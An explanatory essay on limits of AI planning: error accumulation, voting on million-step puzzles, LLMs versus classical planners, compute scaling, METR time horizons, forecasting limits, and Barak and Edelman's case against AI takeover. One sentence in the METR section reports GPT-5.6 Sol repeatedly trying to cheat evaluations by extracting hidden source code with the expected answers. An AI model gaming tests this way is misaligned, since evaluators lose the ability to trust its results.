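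Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to almost zero. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but hardly ever with eight, which takes 255. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although most still had plenty of tokens left.

Shojaee and colleagues then gave the models the algorithms for the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle. The models no longer had to find a plan, but they failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. This is the study's best evidence that execution was the problem.

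The number of moves didn't predict failure well. With ten discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves before its first error, but with 12 discs it made fewer than 50. In the river puzzle it made only about four correct moves, and it failed even with three pairs of people, a version that takes 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of the river puzzle are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples in training.

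*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written mostly by Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, disputes that these results show a failure of reasoning. Its strongest objection concerns the river puzzle, which has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had therefore marked the models as failing at something impossible. They had also asked for the fewest possible moves in the blocks puzzle, which is much harder than finding any solution, even though their simulator accepted any valid one.

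Lawsen also blames output limits. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens, so a complete list for 13 discs wouldn't fit into 64,000 tokens. Some models stopped early and wrote that this was to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote a correct one in most attempts, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials.

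The impossible puzzles invalidate the results for large groups crossing the river, but not the failure with three pairs. The token limit can't explain the collapse at eight discs, since the 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models misjudged how much they could write.

The programs show that the models could state the rule, a standard exercise in programming textbooks, but not that they could follow it for thousands of moves. This may matter little in practice, because a computer running the program will follow the rule without errors. It matters more for plans that no short program can generate, where the model has to choose every step.

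### How errors accumulate

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that its errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the plan. It then completes n steps with probability p^n. Setting this to one half gives the length that it completes half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

At 99 percent accuracy per step, a model has about a 50 percent chance of completing a 69-step plan. At 99.9 percent, that length rises to 693 steps, and at 99.99 percent, to about 6,931. When errors are rare, making them ten times rarer allows a plan about ten times as long. The research organisation METR also uses a 50 percent success rate for its time horizons, but it measures tasks by how long they take skilled people, not by their number of steps.

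A test of single steps can hide this growth. An improvement in accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent looks negligible on such a test, but it increases the number of steps for which a model can follow a rule from 69 to 693. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) cites *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha and colleagues, 2025) for the same point, that small gains in accuracy on each step can enormously increase the length of the tasks a model can complete.

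The formula doesn't fit the Apple results. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move puzzle 95 percent of the time, its accuracy per move would be about 99.8 percent, and it should have solved the 255-move puzzle about two times in three. Instead it almost always failed. It must have made errors more often on larger puzzles or stopped following the rule. One possible reason is that language models tend to become less reliable as the text they read gets longer.

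In other cases the formula is too pessimistic, because the model can notice a mistake and recover.

Running a model several times on each step and taking the majority answer can make errors much rarer. Suppose that every step offers two options and the model picks the wrong one 10 percent of the time, independently on each run:

| Votes per step | Accuracy per step | Length completed half the time |
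|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 percent | about 7 steps |
| 3 | 97.2 percent | about 24 steps |
| 5 | 99.1 percent | about 81 steps |
| 7 | 99.7 percent | about 254 steps |

With three votes, for example, the majority is wrong only if at least two votes are wrong, which happens 2.8 percent of the time. Each extra pair of votes in the table more than triples the length of the plan the model can carry out, so that length grows exponentially with the computing spent on each step.

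The number of votes per step needs to grow only as the logarithm of the plan's length, so a plan of s steps takes computing roughly proportional to s·ln s. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in computing would extend a 1,000-step plan to about 520,000 steps. The same increase would add about ten steps to a blind search with two options per step.

### A million steps

Meyerson and colleagues tested this idea on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write a long chain of thought, and called it separately for every move. Each call gave the model the general strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position, which the system passed to the next call.

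For each move, the system collected answers until one had appeared three more times than any other. It discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, because the researchers had found such answers were more likely to be wrong. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

Suppose that the right answer competes with a single wrong one. The right answer then reaches a lead of k votes first with probability

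1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, requiring a lead of two votes leaves about one error per million moves, so the system would complete the puzzle without an error about 35 percent of the time. Requiring a lead of three leaves about one error per billion moves, which raises that chance to about 99.9 percent. Without voting, the chance would be practically zero.

This method needs a separate call for every move. If one call had to produce m moves, each right with probability p, all of them would be right with probability p^m, and votes would rarely agree when m was large. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of a reliable run grows exponentially with m.

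Voting also needs errors that are largely independent. If a model makes the same mistake every time it meets a particular situation, asking it again doesn't help. If this happens on one step in a hundred, accuracy per step can't rise above 99 percent however many votes the system collects, and the system can't complete plans longer than 69 steps even half the time.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the errors were close enough to independent for voting to correct them. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it got no move wrong both times. But a few moves in the full run were much harder than the rest, and one took 18 rounds of voting. When the researchers included long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain. Discarding those answers removed some of the shared mistakes.

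For voting to help, the right answer also has to be the most common one. If a model picks the right option only 40 percent of the time, a majority of three votes is right about 35 percent of the time and a majority of five about 32 percent, so more computation makes the result worse. This is likely at steps that need an insight the model usually misses.

Finally, the plan has to divide into steps that a model can judge one at a time. The correct next move in the 20-disc puzzle depends only on the current position of the discs. In many other plans, the right step also depends on later decisions. Whether a builder should accept a job, for example, may depend on every other job that has to fit into the same month, so several calls to the model can agree on an answer that turns out to be wrong weeks later. Finding the right answer may require the search that dividing the plan was supposed to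 avoid.

Meyerson and colleagues similarly separate insight from execution, and they tested only execution. They supplied the strategy and defined the steps in advance. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided this way, or can be divided only in ways that would take too much computation to find. In preliminary experiments, they also had models divide multiplications of large numbers into simpler parts, with promising results.

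### Finding the plan as well

Planning competitions test both abilities, because the model has to choose a sequence of actions and write it out without error. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems, 45 from each of eight domains in a 2023 competition. The domains included moving blocks, delivering goods, controlling lifts and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The blocks problems had up to 477 blocks, while earlier tests of language models had often used five at most.

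The models received a formal description of the actions, the start and the goal, along with two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. They couldn't run programs or use other tools. A separate program checked each plan, and any valid plan counted. For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues gave three classical planners, which are programs that search for plans, 30 minutes each per problem.

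They also disguised every problem by replacing its names with random strings. This makes no difference to a classical planner, which ignores names, but it removes any help a language model gets from background knowledge of what trucks and packages usually do. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 360.

| Planner or model | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
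| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, solved 11 more problems than the best classical planner when the problems used ordinary names and three fewer when the names were random. The two were roughly tied, but OpenAI's models had gone from solving no problems with GPT-3.5 to solving 205 with GPT-5.

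Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised disguised domains from their structure, for example by working out that a grid with pushable objects was Sokoban. It did this in four of the eight domains, where it may have drawn on similar problems in its training data. It never identified the other four, yet it solved only seven fewer problems in them than when they had ordinary names, so memory of particular domains can't account for most of its success. It wrote considerably more on the disguised problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens.

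Results varied widely by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best where the same pattern of actions repeats. It solved 44 of 45 sandwich-making problems, against 31 for the best classical planner. In Sokoban, where pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, it solved 15, against 22 for Scorpion Maidu. In the planetary rover domain it solved 16, against 34 for LAMA. In the blocks problems it often unstacked everything and rebuilt, which needs little search.

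Several of the models' plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced a valid lift plan with 1,729 steps. If each step had carried an independent 1 percent risk of a fatal error, the chance of completing that plan would have been about one in 35 million. These plans are also far longer than the 19 to 31 reasoning steps after which Guo found accuracy collapsed, although Guo tested different tasks and used open models with at most 13 billion parameters. The lift plan is weaker evidence of an ability to search, because carrying passengers to their floors one after another always works, and the classical planners solved all 45 lift problems.

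The models also needed far more computing power than the classical planners. Each planner used one processor core and 8 gigabytes of memory, and typically took seconds on the problems it solved. DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues add that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when a plan has to be the shortest possible.

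## What more computing power has bought

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compiles decades of records from five fields on how well programs performed and how much computing power they used. In each field, each tenfold increase in computing power went with roughly the same gain on the usual measure of performance, so steady progress took exponentially growing amounts of computing power.

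| Field | Measure | Gain per tenfold increase | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 104 |
| Weather | error in three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33 °F smaller | 22 |
| Protein folding | match with the measured shape, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | share of exploratory offshore wells that succeed | 43 percentage points | 33 |

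The last two rows deserve little weight. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers on protein folding and found usable computing figures for only five. One of these was for AlphaFold 2, which combined more computing with a new method. The oil figures come from a single company, whose computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 points per tenfold increase, that growth alone would have added about 228 percentage points to its success rate. Thompson and colleagues estimate that drilling also became harder, which lowered the rate by 14 points a year, or almost 300 over the period. Each estimate depends on the other, so an error in one would distort the other.

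The chess figures are more solid, although methods improved at the same time as machines. Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second, but Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer. Still, Deep Blue's engineers estimated that a tenfold increase in speed alone was worth about 200 Elo points, so computing power probably accounts for most of the 242 points.

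### The same gains in other units

Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a gain of 242 points multiplies a player's odds by about four. If ten times the computing power gives four times the odds, playing strength grows roughly as computing power raised to the exponent 0.6, which is polynomial. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) makes the same conversion for programs that learned simpler board games by playing against themselves. The chess results can therefore be described either as linear gains in rating from exponentially more computing power or as a power law in playing strength.

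In 2021 the best chess program, Stockfish, was rated 665 points above the highest rating any person had reached. If the two ratings are comparable, its expected score against that person would be about 98 percent. At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, this lead corresponds to about a 560-fold increase. Logarithmic returns were enough to take chess programs from novice level to far beyond the best humans.

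For weather, even the shape of the curve is uncertain. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws to their data, and these explained about as much of the variation as the original fit. On the power-law fit, each tenfold increase in computing reduces the error in three-day forecasts by about 8 percent, rather than by a third of a degree. Doubling a forecast's resolution takes about eight times the computing, so the computing required grows polynomially with resolution. The error falls slowly partly because the atmosphere is chaotic, so the slow improvement doesn't imply that the calculation takes exponential time.

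A controlled experiment with the board game Hex shows more clearly how the unit matters. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 neural networks on boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9, then had them play one another.

Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. Jones notes that a much simpler game gives the same odds: each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with two draws against one wins two-thirds of the time, because each of the three numbers is equally likely to be the highest.

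But each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. More compute can't improve an agent that already plays perfectly, but on a board with enough room for improvement, a thousandfold increase would add about 1,500 Elo points. The same increase would raise the size of board an agent could play perfectly by only three or four steps.

An agent can also use compute to search during a game. Jones found that each tenfold increase in training let an agent play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, until it no longer needed to look ahead.

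### Longer reasoning and higher scores

Language models can use more computing power on a question by writing a longer chain of thought. On many tests, their scores rise roughly with the logarithm of the computing power used this way. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord finds that a hundredfold increase commonly raises a score from about 20 percent to 80 percent. His examples include competition mathematics and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

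Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, gave smaller returns. Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts that raising scores in competition mathematics from 20 to 80 percent took about 10,000 times as much of this training.

The training also taught models to make use of longer reasoning. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* separates the two effects by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier model he assumes Anthropic built it from. The first column of gains below compares the models at the same answer length, and the second shows how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained by writing more.

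| Test | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 9 points | 15 points |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points |

On the first test, the longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens. Users pay for those tokens every time they ask a question, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training over all its users.

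These curves show how much one model gains by thinking longer, but a new model may have a much better curve. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 88 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at about $3,000 per puzzle, a thousand times the cost of paying a person. Ord's best guess, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), was that AI would exceed this score at human-level cost in less than six years, but it took little more than one. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has since verified that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 percent at 52 cents per puzzle, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. OpenAI had tuned o3 for these puzzles, and other developers may have trained their models on similar ones, so costs may have fallen less on other tasks.

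In October 2025 Ord also argued that reinforcement learning would soon become too expensive to scale much further. Overall progress has not slowed since then, at least by OpenAI's measure. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of an index by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024.

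### Do the curves reveal a law of intelligence?

One interpretation is that intelligence itself grows only as the logarithm of computing power. Evidence from many tests supports this: they need a similar multiple of computing power to go from low scores to high ones, and their scores form simple S-curves when plotted against the logarithm of computing power. Psychologists use similar curves to relate a person's ability to the chance of answering a question correctly. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* attributes the logarithmic gains to the NP-hardness of everyday problems.

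When a test score rises with the logarithm of computing power, we can't infer whether the number of steps the task takes grows polynomially or exponentially with its size, because the curve also depends on which sizes the test includes. Suppose a puzzle of size n takes n^3 steps, and a test contains one puzzle of each size 10, 20, 40, 80 and so on. Every eightfold increase in computing power is enough to solve one more puzzle, so the score rises logarithmically even though the number of steps grows polynomially. If a puzzle instead takes 2^n steps and the test has sizes 10, 11, 12 and so on, every doubling of computing power is enough to solve one more puzzle, and the score again rises logarithmically.

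A designer could even make the score rise in direct proportion to computing power, by choosing puzzles that take 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 steps and so on. In practice, designers have little reason to publish a test that every model already passes, and they often mix easy and hard questions so that the test stays useful for longer. Scores also can't exceed 100 percent, so gains must eventually shrink however fast ability grows.

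Repeated guessing produces similar curves. Ord points to *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study that ran language models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. The share of problems solved rose almost in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of attempts. A problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts needs about a hundred times as many attempts as one it solves once in ten. If a test contains problems across this range, each tenfold increase in attempts solves another batch.

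When two solvers have different curves on the same questions, the difference comes from the solvers rather than the design of the test. In a METR study of machine-learning research tasks, human scores rose more steeply with extra time than the scores of 2024 language models. Making better use of extra time would steepen a model's curve, whereas reaching the same scores with less computing would only shift it to the left.

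### METR's time horizons

METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR estimates how long skilled people take to do each task, has the model attempt the tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as a function of task length. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Unlike a test score, the time horizon has no built-in maximum.

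| Model | Date | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The dates are release dates, except for Claude Mythos Preview, which is dated March 2026, when METR evaluated an early version. The first four values come from the enlarged task set that METR (2026) introduced in January, and they predate a March correction that lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or longer, so a few tasks largely determine the highest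 values.

Estimates of the horizon's doubling time vary with the period and the set of tasks. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gave 207 days. For the period since 2024, METR found a doubling time of 89 days with the enlarged set of tasks and 109 days with the old one. Poleg, a writer who charts METR's results, gives 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

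In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on some abilities remained exponential, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

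### From time horizons to an exponent

A rough calculation relates these horizons to computing power. Suppose that the compute used to train leading models grows by a factor g each year, and that the horizon grows by a factor h. If the horizon is proportional to compute raised to some power a, then

a = ln h / ln g

Epoch AI has estimated that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. At the upper end of that range, g is 5. Epoch also estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Counting that improvement as extra compute raises g to about 15.

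| Doubling time of the horizon | Growth per year | Exponent for compute alone | Exponent including better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 3.6-fold | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 129 days (since 2023) | 7.1-fold | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| about four months | 8-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 17-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 |

The middle of this range is more plausible than the last row, which covers a short period. A hundredfold increase in compute makes the horizon ten times longer if the exponent is 0.5 and a hundred times longer if it is 1. Both relationships are polynomial. The horizon gained about 56 minutes in the two years before Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than four hours in the next nine months. If it had grown with the logarithm of compute, it would have gained about the same number of minutes every year.

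This is consistent with the logarithmic test scores. METR's fitted curve relates a model's success rate to the logarithm of task length, so a model's score on a fixed set of tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of its horizon. If the horizon grows as a power of compute, the score will rise roughly with the logarithm of compute. The two kinds of curve also measure different uses of compute. The exponents above compare successive generations of models by training compute, while the curves for reasoning models show one model using more compute on each question.

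The exponents are weak evidence about the returns to computing, because as training compute grew, developers also collected better data, used more reinforcement learning, let models reason for longer and gave them better tools. A different mix of these inputs could produce the same horizons with much more or less training compute.

A METR study of Anthropic illustrates the problem. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models in October 2026 at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If the horizon's rate of growth doubles while compute keeps growing at the same rate, the calculated exponent doubles too, even though the return to compute itself may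 not have changed. (Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the published report, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.)

Human time also differs from instance size. The exponent compares a model's progress with the time people need, and people may find larger instances exponentially harder too. If people need 2^n minutes to solve an n-step planning problem, a model whose horizon rises from one hour to 16 hours can handle only four more steps. If a long task instead consists of many unrelated small ones, such as correcting spelling mistakes, the same rise lets the model handle 16 times as many.

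Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. Tests can be unreliable for a particular model, too. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's many attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

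Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons in real research are much shorter than METR's chart suggests. He also argues that, at 80 percent success, they grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on the chart predicted. OpenAI's figures support his first claim. Its agents completed only 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight.

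The growth in OpenAI's figures is less disappointing. In March the agents completed 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so by autumn they did better on tasks twice as long. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved.

### Success rates above 50 percent

A model that completes half of its eight-hour tasks may still be unreliable on much shorter ones. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate how its success rate depends on length. Suppose that a model has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured by how long a person would take. This is the formula for independent errors at each step of a plan, with human minutes in place of steps. If H is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

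2^(−t/H)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If a model has a 50 percent chance of finishing one day's work, for example, it has a 25 percent chance of finishing two days' work. By the same formula, the 80 percent horizon should be 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

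Claude Opus 4.5 fits Ord's formula much less well. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50 percent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, from which the formula predicts an 80 percent horizon of 93 minutes. The measured 80 percent horizon was 27 minutes, or 0.09 of the 50 percent horizon.

Errors in the human times could explain part of the gap. METR (2026) estimates that correcting for them might lower the 50 percent horizons of leading models by about 30 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by about 20 percent. These corrections would bring Claude Opus 4.5's ratio to about 0.16. METR can't rule out corrections as large as 60 and 50 percent, respectively, which would bring it to 0.35. Even this large gap therefore doesn't conclusively refute a constant failure rate.

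The epidemiologist Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible formula, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/λ)^κ). Here λ sets the timescale, and κ sets how the risk of failure changes during the task. The risk is constant, as in Ord's model, when κ is 1, and falls as the task goes on when κ is smaller. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this as evidence against his earlier model. With κ at 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is 0.15 times the 50 percent horizon. Ord was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had a κ similar to other models', because a lower κ would have explained its unusually low ratio between the two horizons.

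The risk of failure per minute can decline across tasks without declining within any task. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task, with a half-life of 20 minutes for half of the tasks and 20 hours for the rest. The average success rate falls to 80 percent at about 14 minutes and to 50 percent at about 87 minutes, a ratio of 0.16. Long tasks appear safer per minute only because most of the successes on them come from the easier group. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

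*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao 2026) proves that the time-horizon curve can't distinguish random failure from differences between tasks, and proposes using repeated runs instead. If a model has a 50 percent chance on every task of a given length, it should succeed twice in a row on a quarter of them. If half of the tasks are easy for it and the others impossible, it should succeed twice on half of them. Zhao notes that in 83 percent of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 percent expected if runs were independent. This suggests that much of the apparently random failure comes from differences between tasks.

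Zhao found no evidence in METR's data that the risk of failure declines within a task. For five leading models in the original data, the results suggested that the risk rises, but they rest on assumptions that can't be checked against the data. Results from the newer data depend on how METR obtained its figures for how long tasks take people. The paper is a preprint by a single researcher, who reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics. Even if the results hold, the risk may not rise as work proceeds. Instead, the difficulty of tasks for AI may increase faster than the time they take people.

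These differences matter most for work that requires high reliability. If a model has a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, its 99 percent horizon is about 14 minutes under a constant failure rate and about 50 seconds under Hamilton's formula with κ = 0.6.

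## How far ahead planning pays in an unpredictable world

A planner can fall short because it has too little computing power or because it has too little information. A delivery company that knows every road and address has all the information it needs to work out the shortest route, so a faster computer or a better method can find it. But no amount of computing can determine from the company's records whether a lorry will break down next March.

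### How quickly errors grow

In a chaotic system, an error in measuring the present is about e^(λt) times as large after time t, where e is about 2.718 and λ is the rate of growth. A forecast stays usable until the error reaches the largest size that the planner can tolerate, which gives a usable length of about

T = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error)

If errors double every day, λ is about 0.69 per day. The table compares that case with one in which errors double every five days.

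| Initial error, as a share of the tolerance | Errors double daily | Errors double every five days |
|---|---|---|
| one thousandth | 10 days | 50 days |
| one millionth | 20 days | 100 days |
| one billionth | 30 days | 150 days |

Measuring the present a thousand times more accurately extends a forecast by the same amount of time, however accurate the measurements already were, just as a thousandfold increase in computing adds about ten steps to a blind search with two options per step. How fast errors grow matters more than how accurate the measurements are. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because errors in the positions of the Earth and Moon grow very slowly.

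### The weather beyond two weeks

The formula sets no maximum length for a forecast, since better measurements always add some time. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed a stricter limit in 1969, now known as the butterfly effect. If the smallest errors grow fastest, each improvement in measurement adds less time than the one before. Suppose that halving the initial error adds one day, halving it again adds half a day, and so on. Even perfect measurements would then add only two days.

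Meteorologists have long put the limit for forecasting particular weather at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report that found errors doubling every five days in an early model of the atmosphere. More recent work gives slightly longer limits. One study the paper cites estimates that cutting errors in a forecast's starting conditions to a tenth of today's level would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

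Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts the weather six hours ahead and uses its own output to predict the next six. They started from a reconstruction of the atmosphere on a past date, ran a forecast and compared it with what had happened. They worked backward through the network to find small changes to the starting state that would have made the forecast more accurate, and repeated the process many times.

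They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The changes cut the error at ten days by 86 percent on average, and by at least 77 percent in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted the forecast to 32 days of weather. These forecasts met a common standard for usefulness until day 27.5 and still had some detectable skill at day 33. The changes were about as large as the usual errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere.

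This was evidence that some starting state yields a good month-long forecast, but the method couldn't be used to forecast the weather, because finding the right changes required knowing the weather that followed. The changes might have improved the description of the atmosphere, or they might have compensated for flaws in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another network, Pangu-Weather, its largest reduction in error was 21 percent, on day four, when GraphCast's was 62 percent.

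A follow-up made the second explanation harder to dismiss. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 percent, almost as much as the 79 percent from adjusting only the starting state. They could not separate real corrections from overfitting, meaning adjustments that reproduce one stretch of weather without describing the atmosphere any better. They wrote that this made them less certain that the 30-day result shows a longer natural limit.

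The true limit for weather forecasts could therefore be about two weeks or more than a month. If it is more than a month, a system that could find better starting states from present observations would be able to forecast weeks, but not years, further ahead than today's forecasters.

### Strategy over years

Barak and Edelman applied similar reasoning to business and politics in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022). They accept that AI may become far better than people at processing information, but argue that this advantage shrinks as plans reach further into the future, because companies and countries contain many people whose behavior is hard to predict.

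Their argument rests on a sketched curve in which prediction error rises with the time horizon until it matches that of a simple rule, such as predicting the long-run average. Beyond that point, even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than the rule.

The formula above produces a curve of this kind. Suppose errors double daily, and two forecasters start with errors of a thousandth and a millionth of the system's normal range. After five days both forecasts are good, with errors of about 3 percent and 0.003 percent. After 15 days the first forecast is worthless, while the second is off by only about 3 percent. After 30 days both are worthless. The better forecaster's advantage is therefore greatest at intermediate horizons. But the curve doesn't show whether the intermediate range for running a company is a month or a decade, and Barak and Edelman give no measurement of it.

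Their main data come from Dal Bó and colleagues' study of men's scores on the Swedish army's entrance tests. The table gives some of the average scores, in standard deviations above the mean, along with annual earnings.

| Occupation | Average score | Earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926 |
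| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | +0.4 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent in that ability, about three standard deviations above the mean. Yet leaders score lower than doctors, even though they make longer-term decisions and often earn more. Barak and Edelman doubt that companies would pay executives so much and overlook a better way of choosing them.

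The same figures also partly support the opposite view. Chief executives of larger companies have higher scores than those of smaller ones, and their decisions presumably involve more people and longer horizons. We would also expect moderate averages if leadership draws on many abilities. Suppose that success depends equally on 12 unrelated traits, and that boards pick people three standard deviations above average on the total. Those people would average only about 0.87 standard deviations above the mean on each trait. An AI far above the human range on several of the traits could still have a large advantage. Barak acknowledged in a later discussion that he couldn't rule out a sudden benefit from intelligence far beyond the human range, but he saw no evidence for one.

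### An AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman also argue that an AI with long-term plans of its own would compete against people who use AI, rather than against unaided people. These people would use AI for tasks whose results they can judge quickly, such as writing software or designing a bridge. Barak and Edelman imagine one company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and another that consists entirely of AI.

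The AI adviser can recommend a decision, such as selling a product at a loss, and explain it in terms of something measurable, such as market share. The AI chief executive has an advantage only if it finds strategies that nobody could justify this way. Barak and Edelman compare such a strategy to a chess program's queen sacrifice, which may have no explanation except an enormous tree of moves and replies. A company would have to follow the strategy blindly for years before it produced results. They think that events would disrupt it long before then, and that sensible boards would not agree to it anyway.

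They add that an AI would have trouble learning such strategies. If every action has a 10 percent chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.5 percent of 50-step attempts reach the end and earn a reward the AI can learn from. An AI running a company also can't go back ten years to try a different strategy, the way a chess program can return to an earlier position.

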